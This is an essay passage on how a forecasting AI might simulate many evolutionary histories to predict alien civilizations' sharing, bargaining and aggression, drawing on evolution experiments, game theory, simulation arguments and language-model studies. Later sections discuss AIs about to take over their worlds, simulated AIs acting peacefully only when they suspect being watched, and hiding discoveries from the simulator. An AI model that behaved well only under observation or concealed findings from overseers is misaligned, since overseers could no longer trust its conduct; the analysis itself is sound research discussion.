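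EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. It took between 51 and 721 mutational steps, and no particular simpler operation was necessary. When Lenski and colleagues withdrew the reward for one or two simpler operations, 34 per cent of populations still evolved EQU. When they rewarded only EQU, none of another 50 populations evolved it, even though these populations produced more variants. The populations needed some useful stages along the way, but many different sets of stages would work.

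Chance also affected the outcome. In the population that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely, the step just before EQU was a mutation that cut fitness by more than half. Only two individuals carried that version of the program, and one of them was an ancestor of the programs that eventually dominated. When the researchers reversed the mutation, EQU disappeared. Someone who watched only this population could not tell whether EQU was almost inevitable or a fluke.

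Recent work suggests that such turning points may be impossible to see from outside. Ferguson and Lalejini (2026), in *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, evolved 1,000 populations of programs for 200 generations to classify a number as below 1,000, above 2,000 or neither. Only three populations solved the task, while 529 got stuck with a best program that passed 75 per cent of the tests. Ferguson and Lalejini then restarted each successful population 100 times from every generation before its solution appeared.

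In one of the three successful runs, the chance of eventual success jumped from 1 per cent to 40 per cent between generations 38 and 39, even though the best program had not improved and the dominant line of descent had not changed. In another, the chance of success fell substantially at times as the population evolved. The forecasting AI therefore could not pick out promising histories by checking how advanced the leading species was. It could find the turning points by replaying, but it would need a great many replays. Ferguson and Lalejini needed roughly 37,000 to examine three successes.

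In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026), programs evolve ways to copy themselves while also evolving solutions to various tasks. A lineage that solves one task has often solved a different one first, and the order varies from run to run. When the researchers replaced the evolved copying with a built-in procedure that made exact copies, leaving random mutation as the only source of change, most runs reached a given task from the same earlier one. The original system had more varied routes at every mutation rate they tested.

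If the forecasting AI's simulations oversimplify basic biology, they may make evolution look more repeatable than it is. Extra runs would not correct this mistake, because they would all share it.

### How a rule for sharing evolves

The AI most needs to know how a species shares, bargains and treats outsiders, which none of these experiments measures. The philosopher Brian Skyrms studied a small part of that problem in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996). In his model, two individuals find something valuable that neither has a better claim to, and each demands a share. If the demands add up to no more than the whole, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. Individuals inherit their demands, and those who get larger shares have more offspring.

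The simplest version allows three demands: one third (modest), one half (fair) and two thirds (greedy). Suppose modest, fair and greedy individuals make up fractions m, f and g of the population and meet at random. Modest individuals always get 1/3. Fair ones get 1/2 when they meet a modest or fair one and nothing otherwise, so they average (m + f)/2. Greedy ones get 2/3 when they meet a modest one and nothing otherwise, so they average 2m/3.

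If everyone is fair, a greedy newcomer gets nothing and a modest one gets only a third, so the equal split is stable. But a population that is half modest and half greedy is also stable, because both types average 1/3, while a fair newcomer would average only 1/4. This mix wastes a third of the resource, since greedy pairs get nothing and modest pairs leave some unclaimed, yet no one could do better by changing their demand.

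The starting mixture determines which of the two a population reaches. With equal numbers of each type, the greedy ones do worst and the fair ones take over. With 50 per cent modest, 10 per cent fair and 40 per cent greedy, the fair ones do worst and die out. In *Bargaining with Neighbors* (1999), Jason Alexander and Skyrms allowed demands in steps of a tenth and ran the model from 100,000 random starting points. About 62 per cent ended in an equal split. Another 27 per cent ended with some individuals demanding four tenths and others six tenths, and the rest in more unequal mixtures.

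The 62 per cent figure assumes that all starting mixtures are equally likely and that individuals meet at random, so it shouldn't be read as the chance that aliens share equally. Skyrms showed that the second assumption matters a great deal. Suppose a fraction e of each individual's meetings are with its own type, as might happen among relatives, and the rest are random. A fair newcomer to the modest-and-greedy population then averages 1/4 + e/2, while everyone else still averages 1/3, so fairness can spread once e is above 1/6. Alexander and Skyrms likewise found that individuals who bargained with their neighbours and copied the successful ones almost always reached an equal split.

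Meetings could also be biased the other way. If greedy individuals could recognize modest ones, they would seek them out, which would help greed survive. To predict how a species shares, the AI would therefore need to know who deals with whom, which depends on how the species lives, breeds and moves.

### Fifteen societies of one species

Human societies show how much sharing can vary even within one species. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. People who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, so proposers who expected this would offer as little as possible.

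Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2005) reported the results of the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and farmers. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money to nearly 60 per cent. Students in industrial countries usually offer between 40 and 50 per cent. None of the 15 societies behaved as the purely selfish model predicts.

The Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon made some of the lowest offers and almost never rejected one. The Lamalera of Indonesia, who hunt whales together and divide the catch by detailed rules, offered more than half on average. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some people turned down offers of more than half, probably because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation to repay it. Offers tended to be higher in societies where people traded more in markets and depended more on cooperation beyond the family.

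These players were genetically very similar compared with members of different species, so most of the variation presumably came from culture and ways of life. A simulated history that reproduced human biology perfectly could still produce societies with very different bargaining habits. Unrelated species would probably vary at least as much. But the study measured behaviour in an unfamiliar game played for researchers' money, so a society's average offer may not show how it bargains in general.

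Behaviour inside a group is also a poor guide to behaviour towards outsiders. Peter Turchin, who studies how societies evolve, argues this from human history in *Aliens*. (He is not the Alexey Turchin who helped develop the simulation proposal.) He argues that a person's risk of dying by violence has fallen mainly because people learned to cooperate in ever larger groups, but that wars between culturally different peoples have been much more likely to end in atrocities and genocide. He expects that aliens who evolved under similar pressures would feel no reluctance to exterminate humans, and that even kinder ones might forcibly reform human societies they found repugnant.

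He is extrapolating from one species, and his main example, the European conquest of the Americas, was a meeting between very unequal sides. His argument still gives the AI a reason to record separately how simulated species treat strangers and how they treat their own members.

### What selection alone implies about aliens

Evolutionary theory supports some predictions about aliens that do not rely on Earth being typical. Natural selection needs only individuals that vary, pass on their differences, and leave more or fewer offspring because of them. It is the only known process, apart from design, that produces things with parts suited to a purpose. Anything as complicated as a cell must therefore have evolved by natural selection or been designed by something that did.

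The largest increases in complexity on Earth came when individuals that had reproduced separately joined to form a larger individual, as cells did in the first animals. Most of the parts then stopped reproducing for themselves. Selection favours this only when the parts' interests almost entirely coincide. A human body meets this condition because it grows from a single cell, so a cell in the hand passes on its genes by helping the sperm or egg cells. Complex aliens should likewise consist of parts within parts, with something at each level that limits conflict.

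On some planets this joining may have gone further than on Earth, with whole colonies specializing and depending on one another as organs do. A civilization like that might have little experience of bargaining among its own members, so the AI would learn almost nothing about it from the ultimatum game.

In *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy*, Arik Kershenbaum applies similar reasoning to behaviour. Aliens that move or send signals face the same physics as animals on Earth, so he expects them to have evolved some of the same solutions. He also expects any species that builds advanced technology to be social and to have a language. Both predictions seem reasonable, since one individual could hardly invent and build a spacecraft alone.

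The predictable traits therefore seem to be mostly abilities that any successful organism or technological society must have: gathering information about its surroundings, responding to it, and cooperating with at least some others. The AI could probably work out much of this without simulating anything. Anatomy looks far less predictable, but it matters only where it affects behaviour, for instance by determining how many offspring a species has or how closely related the members of a group are.

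A bargain would depend on several of the least predictable traits, such as what a species regards as a fair share, when it refuses an offer, and how far its goodwill extends beyond its own group. Competition among civilizations with advanced technology might later narrow these differences. The best available evidence about earlier stages is that these traits vary widely even among humans, so many varied history runs would be most likely to teach the AI something here that theory could not.

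## Choosing which evolutionary histories to run

The starting point of a history run largely determines what the forecasting AI can learn from it. The AI could replay human history with small changes, simulate humanlike species with a different biology or ecology, let life evolve from scratch on many kinds of planet, or begin just before a civilization builds its first superintelligence. These four designs differ in how much computation they need, how well the AI can check them against real evidence, and how many kinds of civilization they cover.

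### What each design can teach

Human history takes relatively little compute to replay because people have recorded so much of it. The AI could use documents, ruins, genomes and digital archives to start a simulation in 1900, for example, and skip the four billion years of evolution before that. It could also test its methods against these records. If it ran a thousand simulations from 1900 and hardly any contained a large European war, it would have reason to suspect a mistake.

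Greene (2018), in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, discusses using such replays to learn what would have happened if things had been different. To find out what caused the First World War, a researcher would run very many simulations with slightly different starting conditions and look for trends. Turchin and colleagues suggest simulating about 150 years, from the start of the 20th century to the creation of superintelligence, because most critical choices fall in that period. A simulator could, for instance, count how often a nuclear arms race between two powers ends in a war from which civilization cannot recover.

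The AI could learn from replays how much a species' first superintelligence depends on politics, war and luck. But every run would contain the same species, with the same instincts, on the same planet. If humans are unusually willing to cooperate with strangers, the people in every run would be too, so the AI could not learn from the replays that this trait is unusual.

Being easy to study doesn't make humans typical. A commenter on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024), a LessWrong post about bargaining with AIs, made this point with invented numbers. In the example, as of the Triassic period, relatives of the crocodile had a 20 per cent chance of eventually building an AI that shared their values, while only 0.01 per cent of histories led to an AI with humane values. The commenter thought it would then be suspicious to focus on humans merely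 because we have access to them, and named crows and whales as other candidates.

Simulating altered humans would widen the sample a little. The AI could change one trait at a time, such as lifespan, number of offspring or the size of the groups people live in, and see how the species' bargaining habits changed. Since everything else stays the same, this is the best design for finding out which traits matter. But traits evolve together. For example, a species that abandoned its ten thousand eggs could hardly have children who need fifteen years of care and teaching. So the AI would have to let each altered species evolve for a while and discard those that could not survive.

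Of the four designs, only evolution from scratch could produce civilizations quite unlike ours. It would also show how often life fails to produce a civilization. Turchin and colleagues raise the possibility that humans live in such a run, with an alien intelligence testing different starting conditions for evolution, and that there never was a real Earth. However, these runs would take by far the longest, and most might end without a civilization. The AI would also have only one real biosphere to check them against, at least until it explored other planets.

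A run that starts just before the creation of superintelligence covers years instead of aeons, so the AI could simulate it in much more detail with the same amount of compute. *Boltzmann Tulpas*, a work of fiction that also makes an argument, explains why the detail would matter. A simulator that has seen countless forests can summarize what the raccoons do, but the goals of the first superintelligence might depend on a bug in its training data or a conversation between two of its designers.

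The difficulty with a late start is getting the starting conditions. If the AI copies them from human records, it is replaying human history again. If it makes them up, it may describe a civilization that looks plausible but that no evolutionary process would have produced. In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute compared this problem to describing a gas that was once squeezed into the corner of a chamber and has since spread out. It is easy to write down a plausible arrangement of the gas's particles today, but very hard to find one that would go back into the corner if time ran in reverse.

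The AI should probably combine the designs. It could use rough simulations of evolution from scratch to learn what kinds of species arise, and simulations of altered humans to learn which traits affect how they bargain. It could then simulate the last decades before superintelligence in detail for a varied selection of those species. It would use human history mainly to test the methods.

### Tallinn's search through possible minds

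Jaan Tallinn, an investor and co-founder of Skype, proposed a way to explore many histories without simulating their common parts more than once. In his 2012 talk, superintelligences want to communicate with one another, but light seems slow to a mind that thinks very fast, and signals can never reach some distant regions. If the universe is computable, a computer could reproduce the process that led to any superintelligence in it, so one superintelligence could simulate another and talk to the copy. Tallinn thinks that if two superintelligences each did this accurately, the result could be indistinguishable from a real conversation.

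A superintelligence would first need to know whom to simulate. Tallinn suggests that it might search "mind space", simulating many physically possible superintelligences one after another and keeping the most interesting and useful. Since many of them share part of their past, it would simulate the shared part only once, using what programmers call a tree search. It would run one history up to a superintelligence, back up one step, change something, and run forward again, then repeat this from two steps back, and so on. Tallinn compares this to redrawing the last frame of a film, then the last two.

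Suppose each history has eleven segments of equal length, and the simulator tries two continuations after each of the first ten. The tree then has 1 segment at the root, followed by 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024. That makes 2,047 segments leading to 1,024 endings. Running the same histories separately would take 1,024 × 11 = 11,264 segments, or about five and a half times as many. Half of the tree's segments are in the last level. With ten continuations at each point instead of two, nine tenths of them would be.

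The saving is much larger if the shared part is long. If 1,024 histories have the same first four billion years and differ only in their last century, running them separately would mean simulating about four trillion years, while a tree would need little more than four billion because it simulates the shared part only once.

### How much the endings have in common

The shared past also makes the endings poor evidence about civilizations in general. If an accident in the first segment makes a species hostile to strangers, all 1,024 superintelligences will come from a hostile species. Someone who looked only at the endings might conclude that hostility is nearly universal.

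A simple model shows how serious this is. Suppose the AI wants to know how ready the average superintelligence is to fight, and that this trait is the sum of eleven independent random contributions, one from each segment of its past, each with a variance of 1. A single ending then has a variance of 11. In the average of all the endings, the 1,024 contributions from the last level almost cancel out, but the root's contribution remains in full because every ending shares it. The variance of the average is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/1,024, or almost exactly 2.

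About five and a half unrelated histories (11 ÷ 2) would give an equally precise average. If every segment takes the same amount of computation, the tree's 2,047 segments use as much as 186 unrelated histories, so the tree is a very inefficient way to estimate an average.

Branching becomes worthwhile when the shared part is much more expensive than the branches. Suppose the AI runs several unrelated trunks and splits each into m branches at the end. For a given budget, the estimate is most precise when

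m = √[(cost of a trunk ÷ cost of a branch) × (variance among branches ÷ variance among trunks)].

If a trunk takes 10,000 times as much computation as a branch and both contribute equally to the variance, the AI should run 100 branches from each trunk. If the trunks contribute nine times as much variance as the branches, it should run only about 33 from each and use the computation saved to run more trunks. The experiments with bacteria and digital organisms suggest that early differences can matter a great deal, which favours more trunks.

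A tree is better suited to showing what a late change did, because two endings that split in the last segment share all their earlier history. It is also better suited to a superintelligence that, like those in Tallinn's talk, only wants somebody interesting to talk to and so doesn't need a representative sample.

### Correcting the sample

The forecasting AI needs a sample in which each kind of history appears as often as it does in reality, and none of the four designs provides one. The AI can correct for this with importance sampling, which weights each run by the real frequency of its kind of history divided by that kind's frequency in the sample.

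Suppose 900 of 1,000 runs involve humanlike species, but the AI believes that only 10 per cent of real civilizations are humanlike. In the simulations, 45 of the humanlike civilizations and 30 of the other 100 attack their neighbours, a raw rate of 7.5 per cent. To match the AI's belief, each humanlike run should have a weight of 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.11, and each of the others a weight of 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9. The weighted rate is 27.5 per cent.

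The correction makes the estimate less precise, because a hundred runs now determine nearly the whole result. By a standard formula, the weighted sample is about as informative as 123 equally weighted runs. If the AI had expected to use these weights, it should have run fewer humanlike histories.

The same rule applies within a tree of branching histories. If a simulated crisis has a 1 per cent chance of destroying a civilization, the AI may want to follow both outcomes, but it should then give the branch in which the civilization is destroyed a weight of 0.01. The AI must also keep the dull endings. In *Boltzmann Tulpas*, the simulator reruns worlds with new constraints that favour whatever caught its interest, and discards the worlds it has understood. That may be a good way to find strange worlds, but it can't be used to estimate how common they are.

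Weights can't help with kinds of civilization that the AI never simulated, because there are no runs to weight. They also require the AI to know the real frequencies, which are much of what it is trying to find out. It would have to estimate them from astronomy, chemistry and its runs of evolution from scratch. To plan for encounters, it would need the frequencies among fast-expanding civilizations specifically.

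### Luck in Earth's record

The AI's best evidence for setting up its simulations is Earth's history, which is biased because it had to produce someone to study it. Ordinary statistics assumes that an observer exists whatever the outcome. *Inference for Multiple and Conditional Observers* (Barlow, 2024) deals with random experiments whose outcome affects whether there are observers and how many, and a planet's history is one such experiment.

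Suppose a planet undergoes five great catastrophes on the way to intelligent life, and each has a 50 per cent chance of wiping out all complex organisms. Complex life survives all five on only one such planet in 32. But every species that studies its own past will find that its ancestors survived all five, and may conclude that complex life is hard to wipe out. If the forecasting AI adjusted its simulations until they usually reproduced Earth's history, it would make survival too likely and expect about 32 times too many civilizations from planets of this kind.

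To avoid the mistake, the AI should ask how probable Earth's record is under each theory *given that observers arose*. All observers see five survivals whether catastrophes are harmless or deadly, so by this test the survivals don't favor either theory. But the existence of observers may itself be evidence. Under the self-indication assumption, the odds that catastrophes are harmless rise by a factor of 32, because that theory predicts 32 times as many observers. If the AI instead reasons as if it were randomly selected from the observers who actually exist, and the universe is large enough to contain some under either theory, the odds don't change.

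Some evidence avoids the problem. A dead planet with fossils of complex life would show that catastrophes can be fatal, and the AI could find such a planet whether or not catastrophes are usually fatal. Facts about Earth that had no effect on whether intelligent life appeared also avoid this bias, although it may be hard to identify them.

### Whether humans are part of such a search

Tallinn described the tree search to explain why we live at such a remarkable time. If you win a lottery at odds of one in ten, he says, you should be glad, but if the odds were one in 10⁶⁰, you should assume that you have misunderstood the rules. Living just before an event that may transform the universe seems to him like winning the second lottery. But if superintelligences run tree searches, most simulated moments fall shortly before the creation of a superintelligence, and our position is no longer surprising.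 He compares us to drivers, who usually find themselves in the slow lane because most of the cars are there.

One objection is that we should then be much closer to the end. In a tall tree with two continuations at each branching point, half of all simulated time falls in the last interval between branching points, a quarter in the one before, and so on. If the histories branched once a day, only about one simulated moment in 1,000 would fall more than ten days before the end. If they branched whenever anything could go differently, nearly everyone would be a fraction of a second from the end. Yet in 2012 superintelligence seemed to be years or decades off. A simulator might well space the branching points further apart, since two histories that split in the last second would rarely produce different AIs. But that spacing would be an extra assumption chosen to fit the date, so the theory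 would no longer predict the date.

A second objection is that superintelligences would presumably be more interested in one another than in the people who came before them. If they spent most of their computing time simulating what happens after superintelligence, it would again be surprising that we live before it.

The inference also depends on how we reason from our own existence. For example, three possible worlds could each contain eight civilizations at our stage of history. In the first, they are the last level of a tree with 15 segments. In the second, the tree continues for one more level and has 31 segments. In the third, the civilizations belong to eight separate histories of four segments each. Under the self-indication assumption, our being at this stage supports all three worlds equally, because each contains the same number of civilizations like ours. If we instead reason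 as if we were randomly chosen from all observers, and each segment contains equally many, our being at this stage favors the first world over each of the others by about two to one. Neither rule gives us strong evidence that we live in the last level of a tree.

Turchin and colleagues come to a similar conclusion by asking why anyone would simulate us. They sort simulations by purpose, including AI safety research, science, resurrecting the dead and entertainment. Fermi simulations belong to science. A closely related kind is the "singularity simulation", in which an AI studies how AIs like itself arise. Turchin and colleagues rank both among the most probable kinds, along with resurrections and entertainment. They also extend Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, which was about descendants simulating their ancestors, to simulators of any species. The extended argument doesn't depend on whether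 humans go extinct first or refuse to run simulations on moral grounds, because someone else may run them.

Their ranking depends on guesses about how many simulations each purpose would need. They guess that working out what humans value would take just a few. Their highest guess is for deterrence rather than forecasting: making hostile AIs doubt whether their world is real might take trillions. They also acknowledge that simulations that use little compute might contain no conscious beings, in which case being conscious would be evidence that one is not in a simulation.

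### Greene's termination argument

A simulated civilization might start running simulations too. The simulator's own computer would have to run those simulations as well, and if the nesting continued without limit, no computer would be large enough. Greene argues that simulators might shut down a civilization that is about to simulate its ancestors, just as programmers usually shut down a runaway program. They could try to change the civilization instead, for example by making its people lose interest in simulations, but then it would no longer be a reliable guide to real history.

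Greene's example is Margaret, a computer scientist who has written a program to run millions of simulations of her past, with small variations. To prevent nested simulations, the program ends any simulation in which the simulated Margaret runs the program herself. Before starting it, Margaret realizes that she may be one of the copies. Greene assigns a value of 1 to running the program in the real world, −1 to running it inside a simulation, and 0 to not running it.

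If Margaret treats her choice as evidence about what the other Margarets choose, she should not run the program. Suppose there would be a million copies, all of whom reason as she does. If she decides to run the program, the real Margaret has presumably done so too. The chance that she is the real one is then about one in a million, so the expected value of running it is very close to −1. If Margaret considers only what her choice would cause, the advice is unstable. The surer she is that she will press the button, the more likely it is that she is a copy and that pressing it will end her world, but as she becomes surer that she won't, pressing it looks safer.

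Greene concludes that we should not simulate our ancestors and should believe that we are not in a simulation. He argues by comparison that if physicists had found even a 0.001 per cent chance that a particle physics experiment would destroy the world, its benefits would have had to be extreme for them to go ahead.

The argument is less convincing for the forecasting AI. Turchin and colleagues point out that it works best when the simulators closely resemble those they simulate, and that in a large universe some simulators would take the risk anyway. The AI's goals matter even more. If a paperclip maximizer cares only about real paperclips, it loses nothing when someone shuts down a simulation that contains none. The value of running the program inside a simulation is then 0 instead of −1, so running it can only help. This would change if the AI valued survival for its own sake, or if it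 hoped the simulators would reward it with real paperclips.

Greene's problem affects the design of the runs because the AI would have to end or restrict each one when the simulated superintelligence began large simulations of its own. But the real superintelligences it is trying to predict may well have run such simulations before meeting it, and the AI would not see how the results changed their behaviour.

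### Soares's entropy argument

Soares raised a different difficulty in his reply to Matolcsi. Matolcsi had suggested that if humans succeed in building a safe superintelligence, they should simulate young AIs that are about to take over their worlds. The humans would then give ten planets to each simulated AI that left its makers alive on one planet. A real AI in that position, unable to tell whether it was in a simulation, might spare humanity in the hope of a reward.

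Soares replied that the simulators could hardly ever reproduce the particular AI they wanted to influence. He measures their uncertainty about that AI in bits of entropy, where N bits is the uncertainty of a choice among 2ᴺ equally likely possibilities. If their uncertainty is 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ possibilities, and a billion billion simulations would have less than a one in a trillion chance of including the right one. Soares thinks that to do much better, they would have to simulate the universe more or less from the Big Bang. He concludes that an AI should be almost certain that it is real unless the simulators can run exponentially many simulations.

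Matolcsi answered that the AI is just as ignorant as the simulators. Suppose half of all civilizations build a safe AI, and each of these runs two simulations of an AI that takes over. There are then two simulated AIs that take over for every real one, so such an AI should assign a probability of two thirds to being in a simulation. The details it knows about its world, such as the strength of gravity and the names of its makers, should not change that probability if it can't tell whether they are typical of real worlds or simulated ones.

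Another commenter supported Soares on grounds of simplicity, arguing that a full description of a simulated AI is longer than that of a real AI because it must specify the universe and then pick out one simulation within it. Matolcsi replied that describing a real AI also requires picking out the Earth within the universe, which takes about as long. Neither persuaded the other, and Matolcsi and Soares ended by discussing a $100 bet, with judges to decide who was right.

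Both are partly right. By Bayes' rule, how strongly the AI's observations suggest that it is in the real world depends on how much more probable they are there than in a simulation. If simulators spread their guesses over far too many worlds, the difference could be enormous, as Soares says. But the AI can use this difference only if it can work out which worlds the laws of physics would produce, and a young AI probably could not.

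The argument is a strong objection to Tallinn's hope of conversing with a particular distant superintelligence, since the simulator would almost certainly be talking to someone who doesn't exist anywhere. It rules out much less for the forecasting AI, which can estimate how many civilizations attack their neighbours without reproducing any real one, just as pollsters can predict an election without interviewing any particular voter. But the AI must get the proportions right, and Soares's example of the gas shows that a sample can look plausible and still be wrong.

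### Subjects who suspect the truth

The simulated people and AIs may come to suspect that they are in a simulation, but this need not spoil the forecast. Greene observes that philosophers in an unsimulated world would discuss the idea too, so a faithful simulation should include such discussions. A problem arises if the subjects find evidence that no real civilization would find. According to Turchin and colleagues, people have already run an experiment to look for such evidence. Researchers compared computer error rates above and below ground. The rate fell underground, which suggests that the errors came from cosmic radiation in our own world and not from faults in a simulator's hardware.

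A simulated AI that found a flaw in its world might change its behaviour because it thought it was being watched. Matolcsi's proposal relies on this reaction, since it is meant to make an AI act kindly in case someone is watching. Suppose 30 per cent of real superintelligences would attack a weaker neighbour. If half of the simulated ones realised they were simulated and behaved peacefully, the forecast would be 15 per cent. A simulated AI that guessed it was part of a survey of possible rivals might instead act tougher than it was. Real superintelligences might also be cautious because they suspected they were in a simulation, but the forecast is accurate only if the simulated ones have the same grounds for suspicion.

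The AI could delete any run in which the subjects found a flaw, or rewind it and repair the flaw, as Turchin and colleagues suggest. Deleting runs would bias the remaining sample toward civilizations with little curiosity or poor instruments. Rewinding is better, but it depends on the AI detecting that its subjects have found the flaw, and a simulated superintelligence would have reason to hide the discovery.

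The AI could also measure how flaws in a simulation affect its subjects' behaviour by running the same history several times with different numbers of deliberate flaws. If three flaws made the simulated superintelligences much more peaceful than one did, the AI could estimate how they would act if there were none. This would work only while the subjects did not recognize the flaws as a test. More detailed simulations would have fewer flaws for them to find, but the AI could run fewer simulations with the same amount of computing.

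## Deciding how much detail to simulate, and what it costs

A simulation's fidelity is how finely it represents its subject. A forecasting AI could represent an alien species with a few equations or simulate every molecule in its oceans, which would take dozens of orders of magnitude more computation. A low-fidelity simulation may be unable to predict a species' values, behaviour and bargaining stance, however many times the AI runs it.

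### Six levels of detail

The simulations that need the least computing power use equations to describe whole populations. Skyrms's sharing game, for example, tracks what fraction of a population is modest, fair or greedy, without simulating individuals. Equations can predict some behaviour, such as how fast a civilization grows and which of several bargaining demands will spread. But they can't produce a demand that the modeller never listed, and the modeller has to supply the species' values.

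Simulating rule-following agents takes more computing. Each individual or civilization has its own situation and a procedure for choosing what to do, though the modeller still decides its goals. The simulation can then show how an arms race starts, or how bargaining changes when one side distrusts the other.

A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can also play each civilization by generating descriptions of its values, reasons for its decisions and offers to its neighbours. However, those values come from the model's training text and instructions, and nothing in the simulation shows how a species would come to hold them.

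The AI could instead simulate whole minds in a simplified world. It would model brains closely enough for the simulated people to learn, quarrel and change their opinions, but model rocks and weather only roughly. The AI could use this to predict the values, behaviour and bargaining stances of any species whose brains it already knows how to model, such as humans. The simulation would leave out how those brains evolved and many small physical events that can alter history.

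If the simulation evolves nervous systems over geological time, it also produces values. Animals inherit the preferences that helped their ancestors reproduce, and a later civilization builds on those preferences. The AI must still decide which bodies and environments are possible, and it leaves out most of the chemistry.

A simulation of the chemistry itself could in principle supply all of this and also show which kinds of life can arise. Simulating a whole history this way would take far too much computation, but the AI could simulate short episodes, such as the first steps towards a living cell.

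### Civilizations that follow rules

People have already simulated civilizations at the low-compute end of this range. *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (Kuusela and Roy, 2024) models two civilizations that might attack each other out of fear. Each has a technology level that rises along an S-shaped curve and determines how far it can see and strike. At each step, a randomly chosen civilization hides, attacks or does nothing. An attack destroys the target if the target is weaker and within reach.

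A civilization loses 1 point if it is destroyed. A selfish civilization loses no points for attacking, while one with mild scruples about destroying others loses 0.1. Each civilization sees only a noisy signal of the other's technology and plans ahead by simulating what might happen. At reasoning level 1, a civilization assumes that its neighbour acts at random. At level 2, it assumes that its neighbour reasons at level 1.

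Kuusela and Roy then looked at a strong civilization that expects a weaker one to overtake it. If both were selfish, the strong one always attacked. With scruples and level 1 reasoning, it attacked more often the surer it was of being overtaken, because it assumed that its neighbour acted at random and would be dangerous once strong. With scruples and level 2 reasoning, it never attacked, because it could work out that the neighbour would gain nothing from a war.

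Attacks returned when each side thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the other was selfish. A strong civilization that was nearly certain of being overtaken then attacked in 14 to 23 per cent of trials. The margins of error are almost 25 percentage points either way, so the exact rate is unknown. Kuusela and Roy rely on the contrast with the earlier result of no attacks.

The model helps identify which facts matter. The same two civilizations, with the same weapons, can be peaceful or violent depending on their scruples, how deeply they reason and what each believes about the other. But the scruples are an input to the model, and a forecasting AI would need to know how common they are. The model also assumes that weapons strike instantly and completely destroy any weaker target. Over interstellar distances, the target might grow stronger before the attack arrived, or survivors might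 retaliate, so the model probably exaggerates the temptation to strike first.

Deeper reasoning also takes a lot of computation when there are many civilizations. Each one needs a model of every other, and those models contain further models. For n civilizations that reason at level L, the number of models is 1 + (n − 1) + (n − 1)² + … + (n − 1)ᴸ. Two civilizations at level 2 need three models, ten at level 2 need 91, and ten at level 5 need more than 66,000.

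### Civilizations played by language models

*What if LLMs Have Different World Views* (Xue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes CosmoAgent, a system in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play alien civilizations. Three or five civilizations interact for ten rounds. Each has five resources (military strength, technology, production, consumption and storage) and one of three worldviews (pacifism, militarism or isolationism). In every round, the language model's output determines how fast each of a civilization's resources will grow, whether the civilization changes its worldview, and whether it offers friendship, cooperates, refuses or starts a war of annihilation. A second language model rejects decisions that break the rules or don't fit the worldview.

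The instructions appear in an earlier version of the paper by Jin, Wang and colleagues (2024). Cooperation makes a civilization grow faster overall but limits the growth of its military. A war succeeds only if the attacker is at least twice as strong as its target, and the winner takes half of the loser's other resources. The earlier version also reports what percentage of civilizations survived, depending on whether they started with low or high technology:

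| Worldview | GPT-3.5, low start | GPT-4, low start | GPT-3.5, high start | GPT-4, high start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacifism | 6 | 29 | 84 | 100 |
| Militarism | 0 | 14 | 65 | 95 |
| Isolationism | 47 | 52 | 100 | 97 |

Xue and colleagues interpret their results as support for Stephen Hawking's warning that humans should not advertise their existence to aliens. The results are very weak evidence for this, because the researchers hard-coded militarists to attack any weaker civilization they found. The simulation therefore shows what follows if such aliens exist, but is no evidence that they do.

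When GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5 under the same rules, the survival rate of pacifists with a low start rose from 6 to 29 per cent. A forecaster who had used only one of these language models could not have known how much the result depended on that choice.

In CosmoAgent, civilizations also see distant neighbours as they were some rounds ago, a delay that Kuusela and Roy left out. When Xue and colleagues introduced this delay, militarist civilizations run by GPT-4 changed their public actions in 62 per cent of cases, and those run by GPT-3.5 in 37 per cent. Militarists still attacked less developed neighbours directly, but prepared for war first when the neighbour seemed equal or superior. This gave peaceful neighbours time to arm or find allies.

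### Human assumptions in language models

The main problem with using language models as stand-ins for aliens is that they learned from human writing. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this and propose giving the agents different moral outlooks. But the outlooks they use (pacifism, militarism and isolationism) are human political positions, and the civilizations include Klingons, Vulcans and the "Three Body" civilization, all borrowed from science fiction. In one recorded decision, the Three Body civilization justified preparing for war by saying that it lived in a "dark forest universe". The phrase comes from the same novels as the civilization's name, and the model was repeating it from the researchers' description of militarism, which it had just read.

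*ecl pilled models write constitutions for asi* (2026) reports more recent tests of how far language models can move away from a human point of view. The tests used Nick Bostrom's idea of a "cosmic host", a set of powerful civilizations or other beings whose shared norms a superintelligence might have reason to respect. In 30 invented scenarios, models chose between an answer that favoured human welfare, one that reduced suffering and one that followed the cosmic host's norms. They answered first without guidance and then after reading a constitution, a statement of principles that treated the cosmic host as 90 per cent likely to exist. Simulated delegates with six ethical outlooks helped shape these constitutions, according to the project's page, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*.

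Without guidance, Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the cosmic host in 18 per cent of scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Opus models in 3 to 7 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5 models in 0 to 11 per cent. Almost every model ranked it last on average. The constitution raised Gemini's figure to 35 per cent but Claude Opus 4.6's by only 3 points. A different constitution moved Gemini even further, though it never mentioned aliens or simulations and only instructed the model to choose as if setting a policy for all similar agents. Gemini may therefore have been responding to the argument rather than to the mention of aliens. However, this constitution also dropped a rule that gave absolute priority to preventing severe suffering, which could explain part of the change.

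The tests also included long conversations between two copies of the same model. Gemini ended up justifying even its boldest proposals about the cosmos by what would help human civilization survive. One copy of Claude Opus 4.1 had instructions to be somewhat sympathetic to the cosmic host, but it gave in to its critic by about the 24th turn.

These results are tentative, because most tests used three runs per scenario and language models wrote the scenarios from science fiction, fantasy and myth. The multiple-choice answers also measure what a model recommends, not how well it can play someone else. A model that recommends peace may still be able to play a convincing warlord. The conversation with Opus 4.1 is more worrying for a forecaster, because the model abandoned the role it was given, and a history run would require the agents to stay in character for thousands of decisions.

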